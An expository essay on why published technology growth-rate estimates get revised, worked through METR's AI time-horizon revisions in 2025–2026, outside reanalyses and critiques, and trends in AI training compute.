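# Repeated revisions of technology trend estimates and what they should teach forecasters

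## What a trend estimate is and why it gets revised

In January 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, revised its estimate of how fast they are improving. METR tracks an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which METR expects the AI to succeed half the time. By its earlier figures, that length had doubled every 165 days since 2023. After METR changed its set of test tasks, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the same period. Going from one-hour tasks to 256-hour tasks requires eight doublings, which would take about three years and seven months at the older rate and two years and ten months at the newer one.

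Much technology forecasting relies on estimated growth rates. Moore's law, for example, describes growth in the number of transistors on a computer chip, and researchers estimate similar rates for solar power and for the computing power used to train AI. They publish an estimate, then repeat the exercise a year or two later and get a different figure. Anyone who relied on the old figure then has to work out whether the technology's pace has changed or only the estimate has.

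### Doubling times and yearly growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If that is d months, a year holds 12/d doublings, and so

yearly factor = 2^(12/d).

| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Yearly factor | Factor over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |
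| 4 months | 3 | 8 | 512 |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 | 35 |
| 12 months | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 24 months | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Revising a doubling time by one month changes the yearly growth factor far more at the top of this table, where doubling times are short, than at the bottom. Shortening the doubling time from four months to three raises the factor from 8 to 16, while shortening it from 24 months to 23 raises the factor only from 1.41 to 1.44.

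Percentages need the same care, because they depend on the unit. METR described its new trend as 20% more rapid, referring to the fall in the doubling time. Doublings per year rose 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8, and the yearly growth factor rose by half, from about 4.6 to about 6.9. All three percentages are correct, but doublings per year is the safest unit for comparing revisions because it is what an analyst estimates when fitting a trend.

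### Fitting the line

Take an invented example, the range of the best delivery drone in each of six years.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range (km) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Logarithm to base 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many doublings it takes to get from 1 to that number, so the base-2 logarithm of 16 is 4. Exponential growth adds the same amount to the logarithm every year, so it appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The slope of that line is the number of doublings per year.

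These six points do not lie exactly on a straight line, and real data rarely do. The usual solution is least squares, which finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps between it and the points. The slope of that line is the sum of each logarithm times its year's signed distance from the average year (here 3.5), divided by the sum of the squared distances. For the drones, both sums are 17.5, so the slope is one doubling per year and the doubling time is 12 months.

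The distances in that sum run from −2.5 to 2.5, so the first and last drones each have five times as much weight in the slope as either of the two in the middle. Changing the oldest point can therefore shift the trend as much as changing the newest by the same amount.

Fitting a straight line to logarithms also assumes that growth is exponential. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates as it tests new systems, compares this assumption with alternatives. For AI models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line through the raw values or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also decided against an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off. The early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different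 estimates of the ceiling.

### Vintages, revisions and forecast errors

Economists call one dated version of a set of figures a "vintage". Croushore and Stark (2003), in *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, collected "vintages, or snapshots" of the main economic statistics as they stood each quarter, and tested whether well-known research results still held with a different vintage. The word can also describe one dated, published version of a trend estimate.

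A revision is the difference between two successive estimates of the same quantity. Suppose an analyst had fitted the drone trend in year 4, using four data points. The slope would have been 0.6 doublings per year, a doubling time of 20 months. By year 6 the estimate is 12 months, so the revision is minus eight months.

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, whereas a revision compares two estimates. Forecasters can compute a revision as soon as the second estimate comes out, but they must wait for the outcome to compute an error. Extending the year-4 line to year 6 gives a range of about 8.6 km. The year-6 drone flew 32 km, so the error is 23.4 km, or 1.9 doublings on the logarithmic scale. The recorded outcome can also be revised. If a later check cut the year-6 drone's range to 16 km, the error would shrink by a full doubling, years after the forecast.

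Under the definition of a revision, the old and new estimates must be of "the same thing". *Glossary:Revision* (2021), from Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, similarly describes successive releases as different evaluations "of the same phenomenon". Published trends often don't meet this condition.

### Five causes

Eurostat sorts its revisions into three types. Routine revisions incorporate fuller source data, major ones reflect new concepts, classifications or base years, and unscheduled ones mostly correct errors. These types help users anticipate when a revision will come, but a forecaster needs to know what changed the trend's slope, and for that it helps to distinguish five causes. The drones, with their doubling time of 12 months, can illustrate each cause.

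The most obvious reason to revise a trend estimate is new data. When a drone flies 128 km in year 7, the estimated doubling time falls to 10.5 months. METR adds points to its trend irregularly, with five AI models in February 2026 and only one in the May update. It also skips some releases for lack of capacity, so the points it adds depend partly on what it has time to test.

Remeasurement changes the recorded values of old points. Suppose engineers discover that a tailwind had doubled the first drone's range, and correct it from 1 km to 0.5 km. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 10.5, as it did with the new drone, although no drone has flown any farther. Someone who saw only the two doubling times could not tell whether the revision came from a new drone or a corrected measurement.

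Remeasurement does not always change a trend's slope, though. Had the tailwind doubled every drone's range, the correction would have lowered the whole line by the same proportion and left the slope unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found something similar when it reanalysed METR's data without assuming, as METR does, that the time humans need for each task is known exactly. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis could not test one bias that might change the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the error would grow with task length and so affect the stronger, newer AI models more.

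The estimation window is the span of dates whose data go into the fit. Changing it requires no new information at all. These are the drones again, with the last column showing where each rate would take the present 32 km in three more years:

| Years in the window | Doublings per year | Doubling time | Range three years on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.6 | 20 months | 111 km |
| 1 to 6 | 1.0 | 12 months | 256 km |
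| 4 to 6 | 1.5 | 8 months | 724 km |
| 5 to 6 | 1.0 | 12 months | 256 km |

An analyst who drops the first three years reports that progress has sped up by half. One who also drops a fourth year gets a doubling time of 12 months again. The data fit slow growth followed by fast growth, but they also fit a steady doubling every 12 months with two poor years in the middle, since no drone is off that line by more than a factor of 1.6. Six points are too few to tell which is right. A short window shows a real change of pace sooner, but it also means that one odd drone can look like a change of pace.

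People read METR's series this way. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave its doubling time as about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer history. Comparing different windows can also suggest a revision that never happened. METR's trend from 2019 onwards, a doubling roughly every seven months, hardly changed in January 2026. A reader who remembered that figure and then saw 131 days would have been comparing it with the trend from 2023 onwards.

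A trend estimate can change when the statistical model changes, even if the data and the window stay the same. Fitting a parabola instead of a straight line to the logarithms of the same six drone ranges gives a doubling time of seven months at year 6, because a parabola allows the slope to steepen over time.

METR also uses a statistical model to produce each point on the trend. For every AI, it fits a curve of the chance of success against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Until March 2026, the calculation included a penalty that made these curves slightly too shallow. METR (2026) explained in a note on its modelling assumptions that removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, although no AI had attempted any new tasks. Someone who only plots the published horizons can't tell whether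 METR corrected the calculation or measured the models again. In the same note, METR tried other reasonable curves, some of which lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. Most results stayed within METR's very wide margins of error, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

Changing the statistical model can even cast doubt on whether every doubling of a time horizon represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Quick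 doublings between 2 and 30 minutes might reflect how the horizon is measured more than how fast AI is improving.

The last reason for a revision is a changed definition of the quantity. Suppose the drone analysts decide to measure range with a parcel on board, which halves the figure for the newest, lightest drone and leaves the others as they were. The doubling time rises from 12 months to 14, but the earlier estimate was not a mistake, because it was for range without a parcel. Eurostat warns that the old and new series may not be comparable at all after such a change, in which case it wants users told of the break. The quantity can also change while its written definition stays the same. METR still defines the time horizon as it did before, but its new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, and METR accepted "this slight change in the quantity being estimated"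 in exchange for a better set of tasks.

Eurostat's glossary has counterparts for most of these causes (more information, better estimation techniques and new definitions), but not for the window. This is because a statistical office mostly publishes individual data points, which have no window. A growth rate summarises many points, so someone has to decide which one to start from.

Only new data can show that the technology itself has recently changed pace. Remeasurement and better models improve the estimate of past progress, which may be just as good a reason to change a forecast. A new time window or definition may mean only that the analyst is answering a different question. In practice, a change in one headline number combines several of these causes, as in January 2026, when METR changed its tasks and re-tested older AI models in the same release.

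The published re-estimates for AI, computer chips and solar power now go back far enough to help answer three practical questions. The first is whether the direction of a revision predicts the next error. If forecasters who have just shortened a doubling time usually have to shorten it again, they are revising too little, and a reader could beat them by going further in the same direction. If they usually have to reverse the change, the reader should discount it. The second is whether someone who had planned around a doubling time of 165 days should move part of the way to a new estimate of 131 days, all the way, or past it. The third is how an organisation should publish a trend it expects to revise, so that its readers can tell whether the technology has sped up or the test has changed.

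## The length of software tasks that AI can complete

METR has revised its estimate of AI progress several times since March 2025, usually with enough published detail for outsiders to see why. Most revisions came from changes to the test tasks or to the curves that METR fits to each AI's results.

### From human task times to a doubling time

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR argued that AI agents, which use tools to work through a task step by step, fail more because they struggle to string many steps together than because they lack the skill for any single step. If so, the time a task takes a person should be a good predictor of whether an AI will complete it, and METR found that it was.

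The January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person seconds and the longest take more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and times them. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which is an average on a logarithmic scale, so one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. According to Fithian, 29% of the tasks had no usable human times, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

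Each AI then attempts every task several times, typically six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If t is the human time for a task, the AI's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

METR fits two numbers, h and β, by choosing the pair that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the formula gives one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that 20 variations on one problem don't count as 20 independent tests.

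Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. Its curve predicts success on 98% of attempts at one-minute tasks, 82% at one-hour tasks, 50% at 12-hour tasks and 40% at 24-hour tasks. METR also publishes the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time, which was only about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6.

The curve is so shallow that small changes in performance change the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded on 55% of attempts at 12-hour tasks, on an equally steep curve, its horizon would have been nearly 17 hours. This sensitivity explains much of the trouble METR later had with its newest and strongest models.

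METR then fits a line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date, as in the drone example, using only the models that led the field when they came out. To estimate margins of error, METR repeats the calculation many times on random resamples of its task families, tasks and attempts, and reports the range that covers 95% of the results.

A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes when METR first tested it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would be slower than a colleague who already knows the code.

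### The published versions

| Version | Estimate | What changed | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 7 months since 2019; perhaps 3 to 5 months in 2024 | First estimate | – |
| Version 1.0, with models to late 2025 | 196 days since 2019; 165 since 2023; 109 since 2024 | More AI models | New data |
| January 2026 (version 1.1) | 196 days since 2019; 131 since 2023; 89 since 2024 | New and corrected tasks, new testing software | Remeasurement, with a slight change of definition |
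| March 2026 | Recent horizons down by up to 20% | Mistaken penalty removed | Statistical model |
| May 2026 | Horizons above 16 hours declared unreliable | Newest model too strong for the tasks | None: a warning, not a revision |
| November 2026 | About 3.6 months (110 days) | Much longer and more open-ended tasks | New data, remeasurement and definition together |

In this table, the start date changes the estimated doubling time more than any of the revisions do. In version 1.0, the same tasks and calculation gave a doubling time of 196 days counting from 2019 and 109 days counting from 2024. Replacing the tasks in January 2026 shortened the estimate since 2024 only from 109 days to 89.

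Some readers nevertheless credited the January release with showing that progress was faster. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about the release, compared the new estimates with the old doubling time of seven months and concluded that they had "gotten a lot faster". It also noted that METR's first report had suggested, from only six data points, a speed-up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. The 2025 models did support that suggestion, but they had already done so under version 1.0, before METR changed any tasks. Anyone who had fitted a trend to the old data from 2024 onwards would have known about most of the speed-up before the January release.

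### January 2026: the same models, measured again

Version 1.1 changed both the tasks and the software used to run them. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and altered 53, mainly because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or an AI could easily cheat. Only 102 of the original 170 tasks were unchanged. METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used system from the UK's AI Security Institute.

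METR ran some models through both sets of tasks on both software systems, which separates the effects of the two changes. For o3, another OpenAI model, the horizon was 94 minutes with the old tasks and old software. It rose to 116 minutes with the new tasks on the old software, and to 119 with both the new tasks and the new software. With the old tasks, the new software lowered o3's horizon to 78 minutes, so the rise came from the new tasks. METR also attributed the revision in general to the new tasks, along with some random variation between test runs.

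The published comparison of doubling times since 2023 is less direct, because METR re-tested only 14 of its 33 models and so fitted the two lines to slightly different sets of models. But it published both old and new horizons for seven models, which is enough to check where the change in doubling time came from. The last column in this table shows how much each model's new value steepened the line.

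| AI model | Released | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change | Share of the steepening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March version) | Mar 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 33% |
| GPT-4 (November version) | Nov 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Feb 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% | 1% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 3% |
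| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 4% |

A line through the seven old values has a doubling time of 174 days, and a line through the seven new ones has a doubling time of 138 days. Both lines use the same models and release dates, so remeasurement accounts for the entire 36-day fall. METR's own figure fell by about as much, from 165 days to 131, so remeasurement probably explains nearly all of that fall too.

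About three quarters of the steepening came from revised estimates for the two versions of GPT-4. The new tasks mostly lowered the estimates of what AI could do in 2023. They also raised the estimates for 2025, but GPT-5's 55% increase, the most noticeable change among recent models, accounted for only 13% of the steepening. The GPT-4 models had so much influence because they were the only two from 2023 and came out long before the average release date of late 2024.

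The new doubling time may still be right. If the old tasks overstated GPT-4's ability, progress since 2023 was faster than METR had thought. But the revision depends heavily on two old models, and a forecaster should treat it as a correction to estimates of past progress, not as evidence that AI sped up during the winter of 2025–26.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days through these changes, but that is weak evidence that the method is stable. METR didn't re-test the three oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it carried their old horizons over into the new trend. Because those models are the earliest on the chart, they have the most influence on the slope. The two GPT-4 versions are much closer to the middle of the period since 2019, so even a large correction to their horizons hardly changes the slope.

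METR's new estimate of the doubling time since 2023, 131 days, is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. But as METR pointed out, that interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 share most of their tasks, so their estimates should have agreed more closely than the interval suggests.

### March and May 2026: running out of long tasks

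In March 2026, METR removed a penalty proportional to β², the square of the curve's slope, which had favoured shallow curves. For a strong model, most of the available tasks are shorter than its horizon, so a curve that is too shallow drops to 50% at too long a task length. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, so the same error puts the 50% point at too short a task length. The penalty therefore made strong models look slightly too strong and weak ones slightly too weak, which exaggerated the trend.

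It did not exaggerate it by much. Cutting a horizon by 20% lowers its base-2 logarithm by 0.32, so the AI loses about a third of a doubling. In the seven-model example, Opus 4.5 was released 361 days after the average date, and the squared distances of all seven models add up to about 793,000. Cutting only the newest horizon by 20% therefore changes the slope by

−0.32 × 361 / 793,000 = −0.00015 doublings per day,

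from a starting value of 0.00725. The doubling time rises from 138 days to 141. Even a 20% cut to all five models from 2025 would raise it only to 146 days.

The same correction matters more to someone who uses the newest horizon to judge what AI can do today. At a doubling every 131 days, a third of a doubling is six weeks of progress. A forecast that starts from the newest point is delayed by the full six weeks, while the small change in slope adds only three days for each later doubling.

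By then the wide uncertainty in METR's estimates for the best models was a bigger problem than the penalty. Version 1.1 had raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which narrowed the ranges for these models. The top of the range for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. Within a month METR was testing Opus 4.6, which was strong enough that the range was wide again. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR gave its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and advised against taking the central figure of 12 hours literally. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

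METR's March note on its modelling assumptions altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although this improved on the model's real results, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had forced the logistic curve to be shallow, since a steep curve would have made such failures almost impossible. Without them, the curve could drop faster, and it reached 50% success at a shorter task length. There were no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

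A few tasks at the top could have just as large an effect. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, changed most models' horizons by 5% to 10% but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from the five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. On one of them, the success rate rose from zero to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspected that the result simply reflected how much a few tasks could affect the estimate.

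The human times are also least certain for the longest tasks, where they matter most. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 had measured times, and the rest relied on estimates. METR reckons that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest will include more overestimates than underestimates, because overestimating a task's length can put it in that group. This inflates the horizons of the models that can do them.

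METR tried to correct for noise in the task times by adding more noise, measuring how much the horizons grew, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 was seven hours and 38 minutes. The method is rough, because adding noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. The correction made little difference for models before Opus 4.5.

METR also tested which curves best predicted results on task families that it had left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI did best, and it would have put Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours instead of 12. Combining that curve with the noise correction and using only the private tasks gives five hours and 36 minutes. All these choices are defensible, yet the highest estimate is more than double the lowest. Most of the choices also shorten the horizon of the newest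 AI. A reader in March 2026 therefore had good reason to expect that any later correction to the Opus 4.6 estimate would be downwards, even without knowing its size.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The earlier estimates did not change. But a measurement of 20 or 40 hours for a new AI would now provide little evidence about whether the trend was continuing, and METR needed harder tasks to extend the series.

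### November 2026: a speed-up or a slowdown?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added harder tasks. Some were more open-ended, and others were tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set. The reported doubling time was about 3.6 months (110 days), or 3.3 doublings a year.

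Whether that is faster than before depends on the earlier figure chosen for comparison:

| Earlier estimate | Doublings per year | November's rate by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 1.9 | 79% faster |
| 131 days (since 2023, version 1.1) | 2.8 | 19% faster |
| 109 days (since 2024, version 1.0) | 3.4 | about the same |
| 89 days (since 2024, version 1.1) | 4.1 | 19% slower |

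People do confuse the original estimate with later ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, said the "original plot" showed a doubling every four months. The headline estimate in March 2025 was seven months, and four months is close to the January 2026 estimate for the period since 2023. A reader who relied on the summary would conclude that progress had sped up slightly by November, while one who remembered the seven-month figure would conclude that its rate had nearly doubled.

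Matching the start dates would remove only part of the confusion. In January, new tasks alone raised the estimated rate since 2023 by about a quarter, and the November tasks differ from their predecessors much more than those in version 1.1 did. The change of tasks could therefore account for a 19% difference in either direction. Determining how much of the difference reflects a change in AI would require horizons for the same models on both the old and new tasks, as in January.

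The tasks may also have come to measure something different. Nearly all the earlier ones had answers that a computer could check. In November METR also tested AIs on work that calls for judgement, and they did much worse. When it asked AIs to design new tests of AI ability, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, AI companies have made rapid gains in coding and mathematics by training models on problems with checkable answers, but such training is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to appear. A horizon that includes more open-ended work may therefore be lower than one based only on tasks that a program can mark, and may grow at a different pace.

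### What other analysts found in the same data

Several statisticians and independent analysts have reworked METR's data, and they mostly agree with its doubling time. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an online post about version 1.1, fitted the task results and the trend together in a single statistical model instead of in two separate steps. It gave each task its own difficulty, so tasks of the same length could differ in how hard they were. It estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1 months, which matches METR's estimate of 131 days.

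The post's main finding was that four growth curves fit the past data about equally well but gave different forecasts. The four were a steady exponential, two curves that could accelerate, and one that levels off. The steady exponential reached tasks that need a month of human work in September 2028, while one of the accelerating curves reached them in November 2027. The curve that levels off almost never reached them. For tasks that need 125 years of human work, the forecasts from the steady and accelerating curves were more than two and a half years apart.

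Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that only a steady exponential or a slightly accelerating curve would fit the longer period well. The post's author then added the older models and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although none captured a visible bend in the trend around the start of the version 1.1 data. The two sides disagreed about whether a single doubling time is the right summary, though neither disputed the recent one. A precise estimate for the past few years may not settle that disagreement.

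Drew Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. They also allowed for similarities between tasks in the same family, and for repeated attempts at one task to succeed or fail together. The resulting curves predicted held-out data better than METR's did. Their analysis did not cover the growth trend or use release dates, and they explicitly did not challenge the observed exponential growth.

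They found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, and this range still matters for the trend since 2023. Under version 1.1, the length of tasks AI can complete rose from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 to 320 minutes with Opus 4.5, which is 6.5 doublings. About three of those fell within that range. The models since early 2025 are all above 30 minutes, so the easy doublings within that range can't explain the pace of 2025.

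The flat stretch may also help explain why GPT-4's horizon changed so much in January. If four-minute and eight-minute tasks are almost equally hard for an AI, a slightly lower success rate is enough to halve its horizon. GPT-4's old and new horizons both fall in that stretch, and the change between them accounts for most of the revision. It would be unwise to read much into the revision's exact size, because horizons are least informative in that part of the scale.

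ErnestScribbler's November 2026 check allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which widened the margins on each horizon by 14%. It also counted people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. A task that some professionals fail is harder than the successful times alone suggest, so counting the failures lengthens the human times and raises the AIs' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's own adjustment for noise had the opposite effect, lowering the horizons of the newest models, but the two corrections could both be right.

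The changes in doubling time that this check found were all under 10%, which would keep an estimate of 131 days between about 118 and 144. But the tasks stayed the same throughout, and when METR changed the tasks in January, the doubling time fell by 20%. The reanalyses are good evidence that METR calculates the trend sensibly, but much weaker evidence that another set of software tasks would give the same trend.

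Estimates at 80% success are far less settled than those at 50%. METR's figure for Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes. The post on trajectories estimated about five minutes, defining the figure as the task length at which the AI would succeed on 80% of randomly chosen tasks. Its estimate was lower because the hardest tasks of any given length lower the average. A statistician who works with METR used a similar definition but treated tasks without measured human times separately, and got results about twice METR's for recent leading models. Defensible estimates for the same AI, using much the same data, therefore ranged from five minutes to well over an hour.

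### Horizons inside AI companies

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to METR's whole series of estimates. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their AI does on real work inside the companies, and Naam argues that the horizons in these data are much shorter than METR's chart implies and are growing much more slowly. Naam thinks METR did the best it could before such data existed, but that forecasters should now use the company data instead.

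Naam compares horizons at 80% success for the same AI models and finds that the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable AI available on 1 September 2026, Naam's benchmark-based estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes.

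This comparison leaves out most of METR's own measurements. Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, into the time horizons that METR would be expected to find. Before November, METR's tasks could not measure an 80% horizon anywhere near as long as 26.7 hours. In March, METR's direct estimate of the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes, six times OpenAI's later internal figure. AI improved between March and September, so a like-for-like ratio would be higher than six, but some of the 133-fold ratio may come from the conversion.

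The choice of 80% success also makes the comparison sensitive to tasks that no AI could complete, for instance because the request was unclear or the necessary data did not exist. If 15% of a company's tasks are like this, an AI has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. For an AI with Opus 4.6's curve, that would cut the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to seven. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, no AI could have an 80% horizon. In an addendum, Naam responds to critics who raised impossible tasks, who said the Epoch index might not be the ideal measure, or who said Anthropic, which has released less internal data, might be far ahead of the other companies.

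METR never presented its horizons as a measure of ordinary work. It says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real jobs, that AI does worse on messier ones, and that AI's performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. METR and Naam are therefore not far apart on the level of AI's horizons in ordinary work. Forecasters should not treat METR's chart as a measure of what AI can do in an office.

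The claim about growth is more serious, because a trend can be useful even when its level is wrong. METR found similar exponential trends, with different starting points, in several other kinds of task, which suggests that messy work might follow the same path some years behind. If horizons on real work are growing much more slowly, then messy work is not following that path, and a faster doubling time on METR's tasks is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do long projects for a company.

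Naam's evidence for slower growth at OpenAI runs only from June to October 2026. At the rates METR has estimated since 2023, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about once in four months, and the January revision alone changed the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by more than half a doubling. The mix of work can change just as much, because people tend to give AI harder and vaguer assignments as it gets better. The success rate on tasks of a given length could therefore stay flat inside a company even while the AI was improving quickly. Testing successive AI models on one fixed sample of a company's real tasks, for a year or more, would distinguish slow progress from a change in what people ask for.

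## The computing power used to train AI models

Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications used to train an AI model. Published estimates of its doubling time have ranged from 3.4 months to nearly six months, even though it should be easier to track than METR's time horizons, which measure what a finished model can do. Measuring training compute involves no test tasks and no timing of human experts.

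### From 15 models to 333

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. Its chart showed 15 models from 2012 to 2017, from the image classifier AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play board games. OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail to estimate that compute.

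OpenAI estimated compute in two ways. If a paper described its model fully, OpenAI counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes through the data. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the days of training, usually assuming they ran at a third of their top speed. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.) OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, which is tolerable in a series that grew 300,000-fold.

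AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published a day after OpenAI's post, quoted a doubling time of 3.5 months, compared with 18 months for Moore's law. OpenAI later changed these figures to 3.4 months and two years. The change from 3.5 to 3.4 months raises a three-year extrapolation by only 23%.

In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated, using 98 models from 2010 to 2022, that training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year. They included important, heavily cited or record-setting models regardless of how much compute they used. Epoch AI, the research group that now maintains the data, repeated the analysis in May 2024 with 333 models and found a factor of 4.1 a year. It also fitted a separate trend to "frontier" models, those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and recommended a factor of 4 to 5 a year as a summary.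 Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, lists a factor of 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020.

| Estimate | Period | Models | Which models count | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 2012–2017 | 15 | Well known, and large for their time | 11.5 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 2010–2022 | 98 | Important, highly cited or record-setting | 4.4 | 5.6 months |
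| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2010–May 2024 | 333 | The same, plus widely used products | 4.1 | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2010–May 2024 | – | Ten largest at release | 5.3 | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Since 2020 | – | Five largest language models | 5 | 5.2 months |

The major revision came between 2018 and 2022, and estimates have changed little since. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train the largest language models had grown by a factor of 5.0 a year after mid-2020, with a 90% range of 3.1 to 7.3. It has since narrowed that range to 4 to 6 and kept the central estimate the same.

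### Extending the 2018 trend to GPT-3

AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 operations. Three years at a doubling every 3.4 months multiply that by about 1,540:

1.6 × 10^23 × 2^(36/3.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 operations by October 2020.

GPT-3, then the largest language model, used about 3 × 10^23 operations, according to Epoch AI, so the extrapolation is roughly 800 times too high. Because GPT-3 came out in late May 2020, a fairer comparison stops the extrapolation after 31 months, at 8.9 × 10^25 operations, which is still about 300 times too high. Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, used only about 5 × 10^25 operations, less than the extrapolation gives for May 2020.

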